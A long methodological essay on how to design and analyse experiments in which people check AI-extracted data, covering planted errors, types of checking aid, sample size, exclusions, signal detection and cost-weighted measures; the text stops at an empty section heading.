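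None of these experiments tested showing the checker quotations from the article that support the answer next to quotations that conflict with it, without any argument or verdict. This may be the most promising design for checking extracted answers, and it would keep the part of the output that helped in the DeepMind study. It would still fail if the model missed the conflicting sentence, so the checker should be able to open the article.

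### How the making of an aid can distort the comparison

The CSIRO study shows that an experiment on types of support can easily measure something else as well. The explaining model had to justify every answer, including the injected errors, so the results apply only to explanations that defend an answer. Such explanations are plausible, since SCILIRE prompts its model similarly. But a model that had to decide whether each answer was right might have exposed many of the same errors.

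Participants who saw an explanation, however, had read that a different AI was checking the answers, so they had good reason to treat a favourable explanation as an independent second opinion. The passage group had read only that it would see "a few relevant paragraphs". The groups therefore differed in both their aid and what they believed about it. People who knew that the model had been defending the answer might have read the same explanation more critically.

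The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect instead of defending it as instructed, and Irons and colleagues left these explanations in. Some injected errors therefore came with a defence and others with a warning, and the published detection rate is an average of the two. Suppose a group catches 40% of the errors, a quarter of the errors come with a warning, and everyone heeds the warnings. The group then caught only 20% of the errors that the model defended, because 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%. These numbers are made up, but if people heeded the real warnings at all, the average makes the defences look less harmful than they were.

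The software searched for passages separately for each answer, so the right and wrong versions of a cell could bring up different paragraphs. If the article contains neither "Alberta" nor "Canada", only the words in "location of the study" count toward a paragraph's score, and the three highest-scoring paragraphs may not mention a place. A participant might then reject Alberta because nothing on the screen supported it, without learning that the study took place in Scotland. The wrong main finding shares words such as "capercaillie" and "predator" with the article, so it probably brought up more useful text.

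Real systems also retrieve passages using the extraction, because they have nothing else to search with. But if irrelevant passages appear mostly with wrong answers, people can catch errors just by noticing that the passages are off topic. If such passages also appear with some right answers, people will reject those too, which might help explain why the passage group accepted so few answers. To test this, an experimenter could give a second group passages that the software retrieved using only the name of the field, so that the right and wrong versions of a cell came with identical text.

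The explanations call for a similar test, with four groups:

| Group | What the model has to do | What participants read about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defend the answer | An AI was told to defend this answer |
| 2 | Defend the answer | An AI has checked this answer |
| 3 | Decide whether the answer is right | An AI was told to defend this answer |
| 4 | Decide whether the answer is right | An AI has checked this answer |

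Groups 1 and 2 see the same explanations, so any difference between them comes from the description, and the same goes for groups 3 and 4. A difference between groups 2 and 4 comes from the explanations. Two of the descriptions are false, like the one in the CSIRO study, so the experimenter would need ethical approval and should tell participants the truth afterwards.

Whatever the design, two people should read every aid before the experiment starts and note whether it supports the answer, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The experimenter can then report detection rates separately for wrong answers that the aid supported and those it contradicted. The reading takes little time, since 15 cells with a right and a wrong version each have only 30 explanations and 30 sets of passages.

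How far to separate the features of an aid depends on the experiment's purpose. A team deciding whether to switch on a product's explanations should test them exactly as the product shows them, including their flaws. To learn why explanations mislead people, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they removed the highlights but left the answers' wording unchanged.

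## Choosing the people, the articles and the sample size

An explanation that misleads a member of the public may not mislead a biologist, so the choice of checkers matters as much as the choice of aid. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public, which kept the experiment cheap. Their 162 participants worked for about 46 hours in total, which costs about $550 at $12 an hour. The same hours from specialists at $100 an hour would cost about $4,600, and 162 specialists might be hard to find.

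### Lay participants, researchers and curators

| | Lay participants | Researchers in the field | Professional curators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Little about the subject or the layout of papers | The subject and its methods | Where papers report each field, and the rules for filling it in |
| Reason to be careful | Payment | Errors could spoil their own work | Data quality is their job |
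| Cost | Low | High | High |
| Texts they can judge | Popular articles | Papers in their field | Papers of the kind they curate |

Experts can reject some wrong answers from memory, but they may also accept an answer that is true of capercaillie in general even though it appears nowhere in the article.

Even professional checkers need written rules and practice items. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* audited its trained evaluators' data-sharing labels and corrected about a third of them, mostly because the evaluators had understood the definition differently.

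Experimenters who replace lay participants with experts usually also replace the popular articles with research papers. If the experts then catch fewer errors, the cause could be the people or the texts. Asking the experts to check a few of the popular articles as well would help separate these two explanations.

### Experiments with experts

The closest experiments with experts come from medicine, where researchers have put errors into the advice an AI system gives doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received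 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. Across all six cases, the average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

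In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

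Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
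|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm, because the first column includes any help that the right suggestions gave. The pattern across the rows is more useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

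Diagnosis differs from checking extractions because a doctor has to infer an answer that no document contains, while a checker can find it in the article. Experts might therefore do much better at checking than these doctors did at diagnosis. Their lead over novices could be smaller, because novices can also find simple answers like "Scotland", or larger, because an expert knows which table to look in.

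Some expert studies rely on natural errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. That figure leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked.

### One aid per person, or several

Irons and colleagues used a *between-group* design, in which each person works with one aid. In a *within-person* design, each person works with every aid, on different articles. Kambhamettu and colleagues used this design when they tested links in summaries of medical notes.

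A within-person design needs fewer people because it compares each reader, careful or careless, with themselves. A between-group design needs 128 people, 64 per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5) between two aids. A within-person design needs about 34 if people's scores with the two aids have a correlation of 0.5, though each person does twice as much checking. The smaller sample helps when the participants are experts who are hard to recruit.

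The drawback is that one aid can affect how people use the next. Someone who notices that an explanation supports a false answer may read everything afterwards with suspicion. Varying the order spreads this effect across the aids but doesn't remove it. When the participants are lay people who are cheap to recruit, it is safer to test each aid on a separate group.

Both designs need *counterbalancing*, or rotating the materials so that no answer is always wrong or always paired with the same aid. Otherwise a hard article could make the aid paired with it look bad. Irons and colleagues do not explain how they rotated the right and wrong versions of their 15 cells. One way is to prepare ten versions of the table, five containing four errors each and five containing five errors each, with each cell wrong in exactly three versions. In a group of 60 people, six would get each version, so 18 would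 judge each wrong answer. Every group should use the same ten versions.

### Paying for accuracy

A bonus can give lay participants a reason to check carefully, but a badly designed one rewards people who don't check at all. If 30% of the answers are wrong and each correct judgment earns ten cents, a participant who marks every answer as correct without reading anything gets 70% of the maximum bonus.

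A better bonus is proportional to the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, with a minimum of zero. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything gets nothing, and a perfect checker gets the full amount. Ana, who rejected three of four wrong answers and one of six right ones, would get 58% of the full amount (75% − 17%).

Irons and colleagues mention no bonus. Adding one might not have changed much, since a generous bonus did not reduce over-reliance in the DeepMind study. A bonus could also make an experiment less realistic, because few people who check tables at work are paid for each error they find.

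### Why more judgments don't make up for few articles

Each CSIRO group made 810 judgments, about 243 of them on wrong answers. Those judgments covered only 15 distinct wrong answers, from three articles, and recruiting more participants would not have added any.

Suppose the experimenter wants to estimate how often people catch errors *of this kind*, including ones that the experiment did not use. With *P* people, *K* distinct errors and *N* judgments, the standard error of the detection rate is roughly

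√(s²/P + t²/K + u²/N).

Here *s* measures how much people differ in their ability to catch errors, *t* how much the errors differ in difficulty, and *u* the remaining variation between judgments. Adding people shrinks the first and third terms, but only adding errors shrinks the second.

For example, if people catch 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people and 20 points between errors, u² is about 0.18.

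| Design | People | Distinct errors | Judgments of errors | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one CSIRO group | 54 | 15 | 243 | 6.2 |
| Four times the people | 216 | 15 | 972 | 5.4 |
| Four times the errors | 54 | 60 | 243 | 4.3 |

Treating the 243 judgments as independent would give a standard error of only 3.1 points, half the realistic figure of 6.2. Even 6.2 points may be too low for the CSIRO design, since errors from the same article probably resemble one another. The third design adds no work for participants, because each person still checks 15 answers from three articles, but the articles differ from person to person.

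Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complain that psychologists seldom account for variation between stimuli. Using too few stimuli can also make it unclear what an experiment measures, as Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*. The CSIRO comparison of simple and synthesized answers has this problem. An extreme example is *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, which used a single patient case and warns against drawing general conclusions about medical decisions from the results.

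The usual statistical remedy is a *mixed-effects model*. For wrong answers, one could model the probability *p* that a checker rejects the answer as

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + aid + person + error + (error × aid).

The last three terms are *random effects*. The model treats the people and errors in the experiment as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. The last term is easy to forget. If every group sees the same errors, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, but the effect of an explanation can still vary from error to error. An explanation might completely disguise the false main finding without disguising "Alberta" at all. With fewer errors, the comparison between groups depends more on which ones the experimenter happened to write.

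Irons and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on each person's average scores, with no random effect for items. Their tests therefore support conclusions about similar people judging these same answers. Extending those conclusions to other articles takes judgment. A better model wouldn't have helped much, because three articles are too few to estimate how much articles vary. A dozen articles with five fields each would be a much better basis for generalising to other articles.

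### How many people

A study comparing two separate groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting a difference of size *d*. A large difference (0.8) needs about 26 people per group, a medium one (0.5) 64, and a small one (0.2) almost 400.

Irons and colleagues chose 54 people per group to have 80% power to detect a medium effect. That sample size gives about that much power for a test of all three groups together. For a comparison of two groups, the power is about 73% for a medium difference and 17% for a small one, so they could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy.

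Many studies are far smaller. *It makes you think* (2025), an experiment on prompting people to think critically while working with AI, had 12 people per condition and, by its own calculation, a power of 0.47 even for large effects. Studies with low power are more likely to miss real effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that they also tend to overestimate the size of the effects they do find.

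The formula ignores differences between items, so a simulation is better. For example, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) ran a pilot with 57 people and fitted a mixed-effects model to the results. The team then replaced the pilot's effects with the ones they wanted to be able to detect, generated artificial datasets of 100 to 500 people, and counted how often the analysis found the effects. With 300 people, it found them more than 80% of the time, and the final sample was 304. For extraction checking, the experimenter should vary the number of articles in the simulation as well as the number of people.

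### A trial too small and too easy to compare accuracy

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-assisted extraction with five experienced reviewers at a Japanese centre for infectious diseases. This is the trial that Challener and O'Horo criticised for its easy fields. Each reviewer worked on four papers about mpox in a crossover design, doing some tasks with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and others without.

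Participants completed 20 tasks in the trial, enough to detect the ten-minute saving the team hoped for. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes per paper, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

Accuracy was 100% in both conditions (9 of 9 tasks with the summaries and 11 of 11 without). The paper concludes that the reviewers worked faster while "maintaining perfect data accuracy". But the exact 95% confidence intervals for accuracy extend down to 66% with the summaries and 72% without. With so few tasks, the trial could have missed a noticeable drop in accuracy caused by the summaries.

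More tasks of the same kind might not have helped, because nobody made a mistake that counted. The standard was forgiving, with one specialist judging whether each task conveyed the intended meaning of the paper. The model had read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of an average one, and that was enough. When everyone gets everything right, no statistical model can compare the groups, and Ishikane and colleagues report that they couldn't estimate theirs. A pilot would have revealed the problem. If pilot participants catch nearly every error, the experimenter needs harder errors before recruiting anyone else.

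### Leaving people out

The CSIRO rules for replacing participants who rushed or hardly used the supporting information make sense for studying how people use an aid. But they make the results too optimistic about how well people check, because they remove checkers a manager should worry about, such as someone who ticks five boxes in 20 seconds.

Exclusion rules can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose 30 of 100 people in the article group never open the article and accept every answer, while the other 70 catch 70% of the errors. In the explanation group, 10 of 100 skip the explanations and accept every answer, while the other 90 catch 40%. If the people who skipped are excluded, the article group leads by 30 percentage points. If everyone is included, it catches 49% of the errors and the explanation group catches 36%, a lead of 13 points.

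The number of people excluded can differ widely between conditions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compared three kinds of AI support with no support and recruited 551 people to end up with at least 85 in each condition. The team excluded 38, 19 and 9 people from the three conditions with support. By subtraction, it excluded up to 145 from the condition without support, which would be over 60% of the people in it. To avoid very uneven groups, the team assigned only the first 400 people at random and put the rest in the conditions that needed more people.

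Irons and colleagues don't report how many people they replaced, or in which groups. Their main finding probably still holds, because the passage and explanation groups, which differed most in detection, had to meet the same threshold. The gap between the article and explanation groups is less certain, since its size could partly reflect who remained in each group.

Excluding experts who don't look up the answer could remove the best checkers, who may already know it. In the trial with 44 physicians, consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Requiring everyone to consult it would have excluded the rest, many of them for using their own judgment.

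Experimenters should therefore report two analyses. One includes everyone they assigned to a group, even people who never opened the supporting information, and estimates the effect of providing an aid. Medical researchers call this *intention to treat*, and Ishikane and colleagues used it. The other includes only people who used the supporting information and describes how they judged with it, though the groups may no longer be comparable. Experimenters should also report how many people they excluded from each group and why. Before random assignment, they can screen out bots and people who can't follow the instructions, because the aid can't yet have affected who stays.

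## Measuring accuracy and acceptance

In the CSIRO study, overall accuracy largely obscured how many errors the explanation group missed, but readers can calculate each group's detection rate from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues published.

### From accuracy and acceptance to detection

With the same symbols as before (*e* for the error rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false rejection rate), the two published rates are

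accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − F) + eD

acceptance = (1 − e)(1 − F) + e(1 − D).

The first term is the same in both lines, because accepting a right answer raises accuracy and acceptance alike. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves e(2D − 1), so

D = ½[1 + (accuracy − acceptance)/e].

Adding the two lines gives the other rate:

1 − F = (accuracy + acceptance − e) / (2(1 − e)).

The article group had an accuracy of 85.7% and an acceptance rate of 71.5%. The difference of 0.142, divided by an error rate of 0.3, is 0.473, and half of 1.473 is about 74%. The same steps for all three groups give:

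| Group | Wrong answers rejected (D) | Right answers accepted (1 − F) | Right answers rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 74% | 91% | 9% |
| Passage | 81% | 84% | 16% |
| Explanation | 41% | 98% | 2% |

These percentages are recalculated from the averages that Irons and colleagues published, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The paper gives this share as 30% "on average", and it may have shifted a little when the team dropped articles on which people hadn't used the supporting information. If the share was 28% or 32%, the detection rates would change by only about two percentage points.

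The estimates also fit the published effect sizes. The explanation group's estimated detection rate is 33 points below the article group's and 40 points below the passage group's. Given the reported Cohen's *d* (1.18 and 1.78), individual detection rates would have a standard deviation of 23 to 28 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five errors.

The formula for *D* also gives a quick way to check results in other papers. If a group's acceptance rate is higher than its accuracy, the group caught fewer than half of the errors. This was true of the explanation group, whose acceptance rate was 86.5% and whose accuracy was 80.8%.

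*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out an equivalent system of equations and offers a free tool that solves it. The paper applies the equations to an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which about 67% of the AI's recommendations were right. People shown one kind of explanation accepted 86% of the recommendations and were right 61.5% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting everything. The equations show that they rejected about 13% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones, which means they couldn't tell the two apart.

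### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker can miss an error because the wrong answer looks right, or because it looks doubtful but not doubtful enough to reject. *Signal detection theory*, a standard model in psychology, separates these two causes.

In this model, a checker forms an impression of how wrong each answer looks. Some right answers look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The checker rejects every answer that looks worse than some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold. A checker with a *c* of zero misses the same share of wrong answers as they reject of right ones. A positive *c* means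 the checker needs more evidence before rejecting an answer.

The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, assume that both curves are equally wide. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, they become

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½[z(D) + z(F)].

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The passage group caught 81% of the errors (z = 0.87) and rejected 16% of the right answers (z = −1.00), which gives a d′ of 1.87 and a *c* of 0.07. (A paper that counts accepting good advice as the hit will get the same d′, but its *c* will have the opposite sign.)

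| Group | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Passage | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Explanation | 1.83 | 1.15 |

On these figures, the three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but the explanation group was much more reluctant to reject anything. With the same sensitivity and the article group's criterion, it would have caught about 71% of the errors and rejected about 10% of the right answers. This suggests that its members may only have needed a reason to be stricter, rather than the better evidence that people need when they can't see the errors.

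Supporting information can also make a checker too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models rejected more of the correct recommendations when the assistant described its own checks in more detail. In the most susceptible model, this rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail, so they would have seemed excellent checkers if only the detection rate had been measured. People may react differently, but a study of people that reports only detection could miss the same problem.

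### How far to trust these values

The explanation group's criterion is clearly higher than the others'. The claim that its sensitivity was similar is much weaker.

One reason is that the group's false rejection rate of 2% corresponds to only about 11 rejections among some 567 judgments of right answers. The function *z* is very steep near 0% and 100%, so a small change in a rate there changes d′ a lot. If 28% of the group's answers were wrong instead of 30%, its d′ would be 1.6, and at 32% it would be 2.3. The article group's d′ would stay between 1.95 and 2.00 over the same range.

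Averaging rates across checkers can also make a group look less sensitive than its members are. Suppose two checkers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other 1.5. Their average detection rate is 57.5% and their average false rejection rate is about 8%, which gives a d′ of 1.6. This underestimation could have affected the three groups to different degrees.

The assumption that the curves are equally wide is also doubtful, because the wrong answers ranged from "Alberta, Canada" to recommended actions that were partly right. If impressions of wrong answers varied 1.5 times as much as impressions of right ones, the centres would be separated by about 2.3 standard deviations of the right-answer curve in the article and passage groups, and by about 1.7 in the explanation group. Explanations would then have reduced sensitivity as well as raising the criterion.

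Confidence ratings can help to settle this. The CSIRO participants' ratings from 1 to 5, combined with their ticks and crosses, form a ten-step scale from "surely correct" to "surely incorrect". An analyst can calculate *D* and *F* for a cut-off at each step and use the results to estimate the width of both curves.

Finally, the group's d′ combines errors people noticed themselves with errors the explanations revealed. If a quarter of the errors came with a warning that everyone heeded, as in the earlier example, d′ for the errors that the explanations supported was only about 1.25.

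Calculating d′ for each person avoids the averaging problem, but it fails when someone catches all four of their errors, because *z* is infinite for a detection rate of 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of possible hits, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. It does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction.

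With so few errors, the correction strongly affects the result. On a table with four wrong answers and eleven right ones, someone who catches every error and rejects nothing else gets a d′ of 3.0, the highest possible score. Someone who accepts all 15 answers without reading them should get zero but gets 0.45, because the correction changes a rate based on four answers more than one based on eleven.

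It is better to fit a single model to everyone's judgments:

probability of rejecting = Φ(d′x − c),

where *x* is ½ for a wrong answer and −½ for a right one, and Φ is the reverse of *z*. With random effects for people and items, the model can estimate d′ and *c* for each group even if some people caught everything or nothing.

### Should people accept 70% of the answers?

Irons and colleagues used a 70% benchmark for acceptance. A perfect checker would meet it, because 70% of the answers were right, but so would someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random. That person would accept 70% of both the right and the wrong answers, and so would judge only 58% of the answers correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

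Schoeffer and colleagues work through the same case and show that someone who accepts 70% of the answers when 70% are right can have any accuracy from 40% to 100%. Chloe met the equivalent benchmark by accepting 60% of the answers when 60% were right, but she made eight mistakes in ten judgments because she rejected four right answers and accepted all four wrong ones.

The acceptance rate equals the share of right answers when there are as many missed errors as false rejections. The two were close in the article group, which accepted about 79 wrong answers and rejected about 64 right ones for every 1,000 it checked. The difference of 15 put its acceptance rate at 71.5%, slightly above the 70% of answers that were right.

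The benchmark is more informative when a group's acceptance rate differs from it. A group that accepts 86.5% of the answers when only 70% are right must have accepted at least 16.5 wrong answers per hundred. But the size of the gap doesn't show which group checked best. The passage group probably caught the most errors, even though its acceptance rate was significantly below 70%, which Irons and colleagues describe as a tendency towards under-reliance.

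### What happens when 5% of the answers are wrong

The accuracy figures also depend on the chosen error rate of 30%. Putting the estimated *D* and *F* back into the formula with a new *e* gives an estimate of accuracy at another error rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, assuming that people would check in the same way at both rates, although they would probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

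| Group | Missed errors, 30% wrong | False rejections, 30% wrong | Missed errors, 5% wrong | False rejections, 5% wrong | Accuracy, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 79 | 64 | 13 | 87 | 90% |
| Passage | 58 | 111 | 10 | 151 | 84% |
| Explanation | 178 | 14 | 30 | 18 | 95% |
| Accept everything | 300 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The explanation group had the lowest accuracy in the experiment, but it would have the highest at an error rate of 5%. It would be more accurate than the passage group at error rates below about 26%, and more accurate than the article group below about 18%, but still no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

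Checking raises accuracy only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones, which happens when *e* is greater than F/(F + D). That threshold is about 11% for the article group, 16% for the passage group and 5% for the explanation group. When *e* is below the threshold, checking makes the table less accurate, if each rejected answer counts as lost.

Most teams would see it differently. If a second person looks at every rejected answer, a false rejection takes some time but doesn't harm the dataset, so the important measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 5% of the extracted answers were wrong, this share would be 1.5% in the article group, 1.2% in the passage group and 3.1% in the explanation group, compared with 5% if nobody checked. By this measure the passage group ranks first and the explanation group last, the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

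### Putting a price on mistakes

A team can choose between these rankings by deciding what each mistake costs. If a missed error costs *M* and a false rejection costs *R*, the expected cost per answer is

M × e(1 − D) + R × (1 − e)F.

Suppose a curator who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to check and restore a wrongly rejected answer, so each false rejection costs $1. If a missed error also costs $1 and 5% of the answers are wrong, the mistakes in 1,000 answers would cost $48 with explanations, $100 with the article and $160 with passages. If a missed error costs $20, the totals would be $613, $350 and $344. The article becomes cheaper than explanations when a missed error costs about four times as much as a false rejection, and passages become cheaper than the article when it costs about 18 times as much.

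These totals leave out the time people spend checking and the work of correcting the errors they catch. They also give every missed error the same weight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In a systematic review, a wrong effect size can change the conclusion, while a wrong entry for the technology used might not affect anything. A team can use a separate *M* for each field if the experiment has detection results by field.

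Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the *F-score* to weight the two mistakes. It combines *precision*, here the share of accepted answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of right answers that people accept. One version gives more weight to accepted errors than to false rejections. But the score gives no direct credit for rejecting a wrong answer, so people who reject nothing can still score well. Accepting everything earns an ordinary F-score of 82% when 30% of the answers are wrong, and 97% when 5% are. Separate penalties for the two mistakes are easier to interpret, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

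### Measures of appropriate reliance

Detection and acceptance rates don't show how much the AI's answer influenced the checker. Someone who accepts "Scotland" may have trusted the AI, or may have found Scotland in the article before looking at the extraction. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then let them revise it. They count only the cases in which the two answers differ and one of them is right:

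- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers that people correct after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** = right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

In their experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. For about half of them, the advice also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% without highlights and 69% with them).

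The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so it is worth reporting both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features, but less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from tasks such as medical diagnosis and detecting misinformation. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The typical mistake was therefore to reject correct advice, whereas the CSIRO group given explanations accepted the AI's answers too often.

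Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently and having a second person settle disagreements. They estimate that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. But when the AI was wrong, this method would be about 12 points less accurate, so a team that adopted it for the higher accuracy could end up with more of the AI's errors in its data.

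Schemmer and colleagues' measures don't fit the CSIRO design, because participants gave no answer before they saw the extraction. Asking for one would require people to extract the data themselves, which is the work the AI is supposed to save them. It would also change how they judge the AI's answer, since people can become attached to their first answer. Two free-text answers are also rarely identical, so someone would have to decide whether "Scotland" and "the Cairngorms" disagree.

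The measures do suit reviews in which a person extracts the data and an AI tool acts as the second reviewer. The person has already answered, so the experimenter can record whether they change their answer for better or worse. Such an experiment needs many items, though, because each measure uses only some of them. Schemmer and colleagues showed each person eight wrong recommendations, but people's first answers were right only about 55% of the time, so relative self-reliance was based on four or five cases per person.

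*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also requires a human answer to compare with the AI's. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then divides the person's losses into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, it calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they followed the AI exactly as often as the person did.

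This distinction led Guo and colleagues to reinterpret an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

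This split also applies roughly to checking, with rejection in place of the human answer. In the CSIRO explanation group, accuracy was 19.2 points short of perfect. A checker who accepted 86.5% of the answers, as this group did, would fall 16.5 points short even with the best choice of which to accept, so only 2.7 points came from accepting the wrong ones. In the article group, the number of acceptances accounts for 1.5 of the 14.3 points lost, and the choice of answers accounts for the other 12.8.

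This doesn't mean the explanation group was better at spotting errors. It rejected so few answers that it had little opportunity to reject the wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues' score for the quality of reliance also takes the acceptance rate as given, so it has the same weakness. On the CSIRO averages, the score is 0.78 for the article group, 0.81 for the passage group and 0.90 for the explanation group, which missed the most errors.

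### What a results table should contain

Experiments on checking should report results for right and wrong answers separately, because a combined score can improve even when people don't get better at detecting wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

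Plain counts are the most useful entries because readers can calculate every rate from them. The counts below for the CSIRO study are rough estimates from the published averages and ignore the articles that the researchers excluded.

| | Article | Passage | Explanation | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 54 | 54 | – |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 243 | 179 | 196 | 98 | 0 |
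| Right answers rejected, of 567 | 52 | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate | 71% | 65% | 87% | 100% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 accepted, if 5% are wrong | 15 | 12 | 31 | 50 |

The last column shows how much of each score people could have earned without reading anything. The bottom row should use the error rate of the tool readers are likely to have. If that rate is unknown, the experimenter can give the figure for two or three rates.

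Detection and false rejection rates should come with confidence intervals from a model that accounts for differences between people and between items. If the paper reports d′ and *c*, it should specify which response counts as a hit and how the analysis handled rates of 0% and 100%. A second table could fit on half a page and list each of the 15 planted errors with the number of people in each group who saw it and the number who rejected it.

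## Measuring time, confidence and trust

Teams give checkers passages or explanations mainly to save time, and in the CSIRO study both saved time. How much of the saving is real depends on what the experimenters timed and how many errors people caught. Experimenters usually also ask people how confident they were, how much they trusted the AI and how hard the work felt. These ratings record people's impressions of checking, and people can feel confident while missing most of the errors.

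### When the clock starts and stops

Irons and colleagues timed each judgment from one button press or page load to the next. This is easy to log, but it can assign reading time to the wrong answer. Someone in the article group might read the whole capercaillie article before judging the location, then judge the other four answers from memory. The first judgment would be recorded as slow and the other four as fast, although the reading helped with all five. The problem is smaller with passages and explanations, because each answer has its own text.

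It is safer to time the whole article, from when the table appears until the person clicks "Continue", and divide by the number of answers. An experimenter who needs times for single answers can show one answer at a time and stop timing when the person marks it with a tick or cross, before the confidence question. Session length is a poor substitute because, at the published averages, 15 judgments took less than nine minutes of the 17-minute session.

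Removing long pauses from the log as if they were breaks is risky. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 people as they checked code from an AI agent. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they found and fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking in those pauses.

### Slow judgments and missing ones

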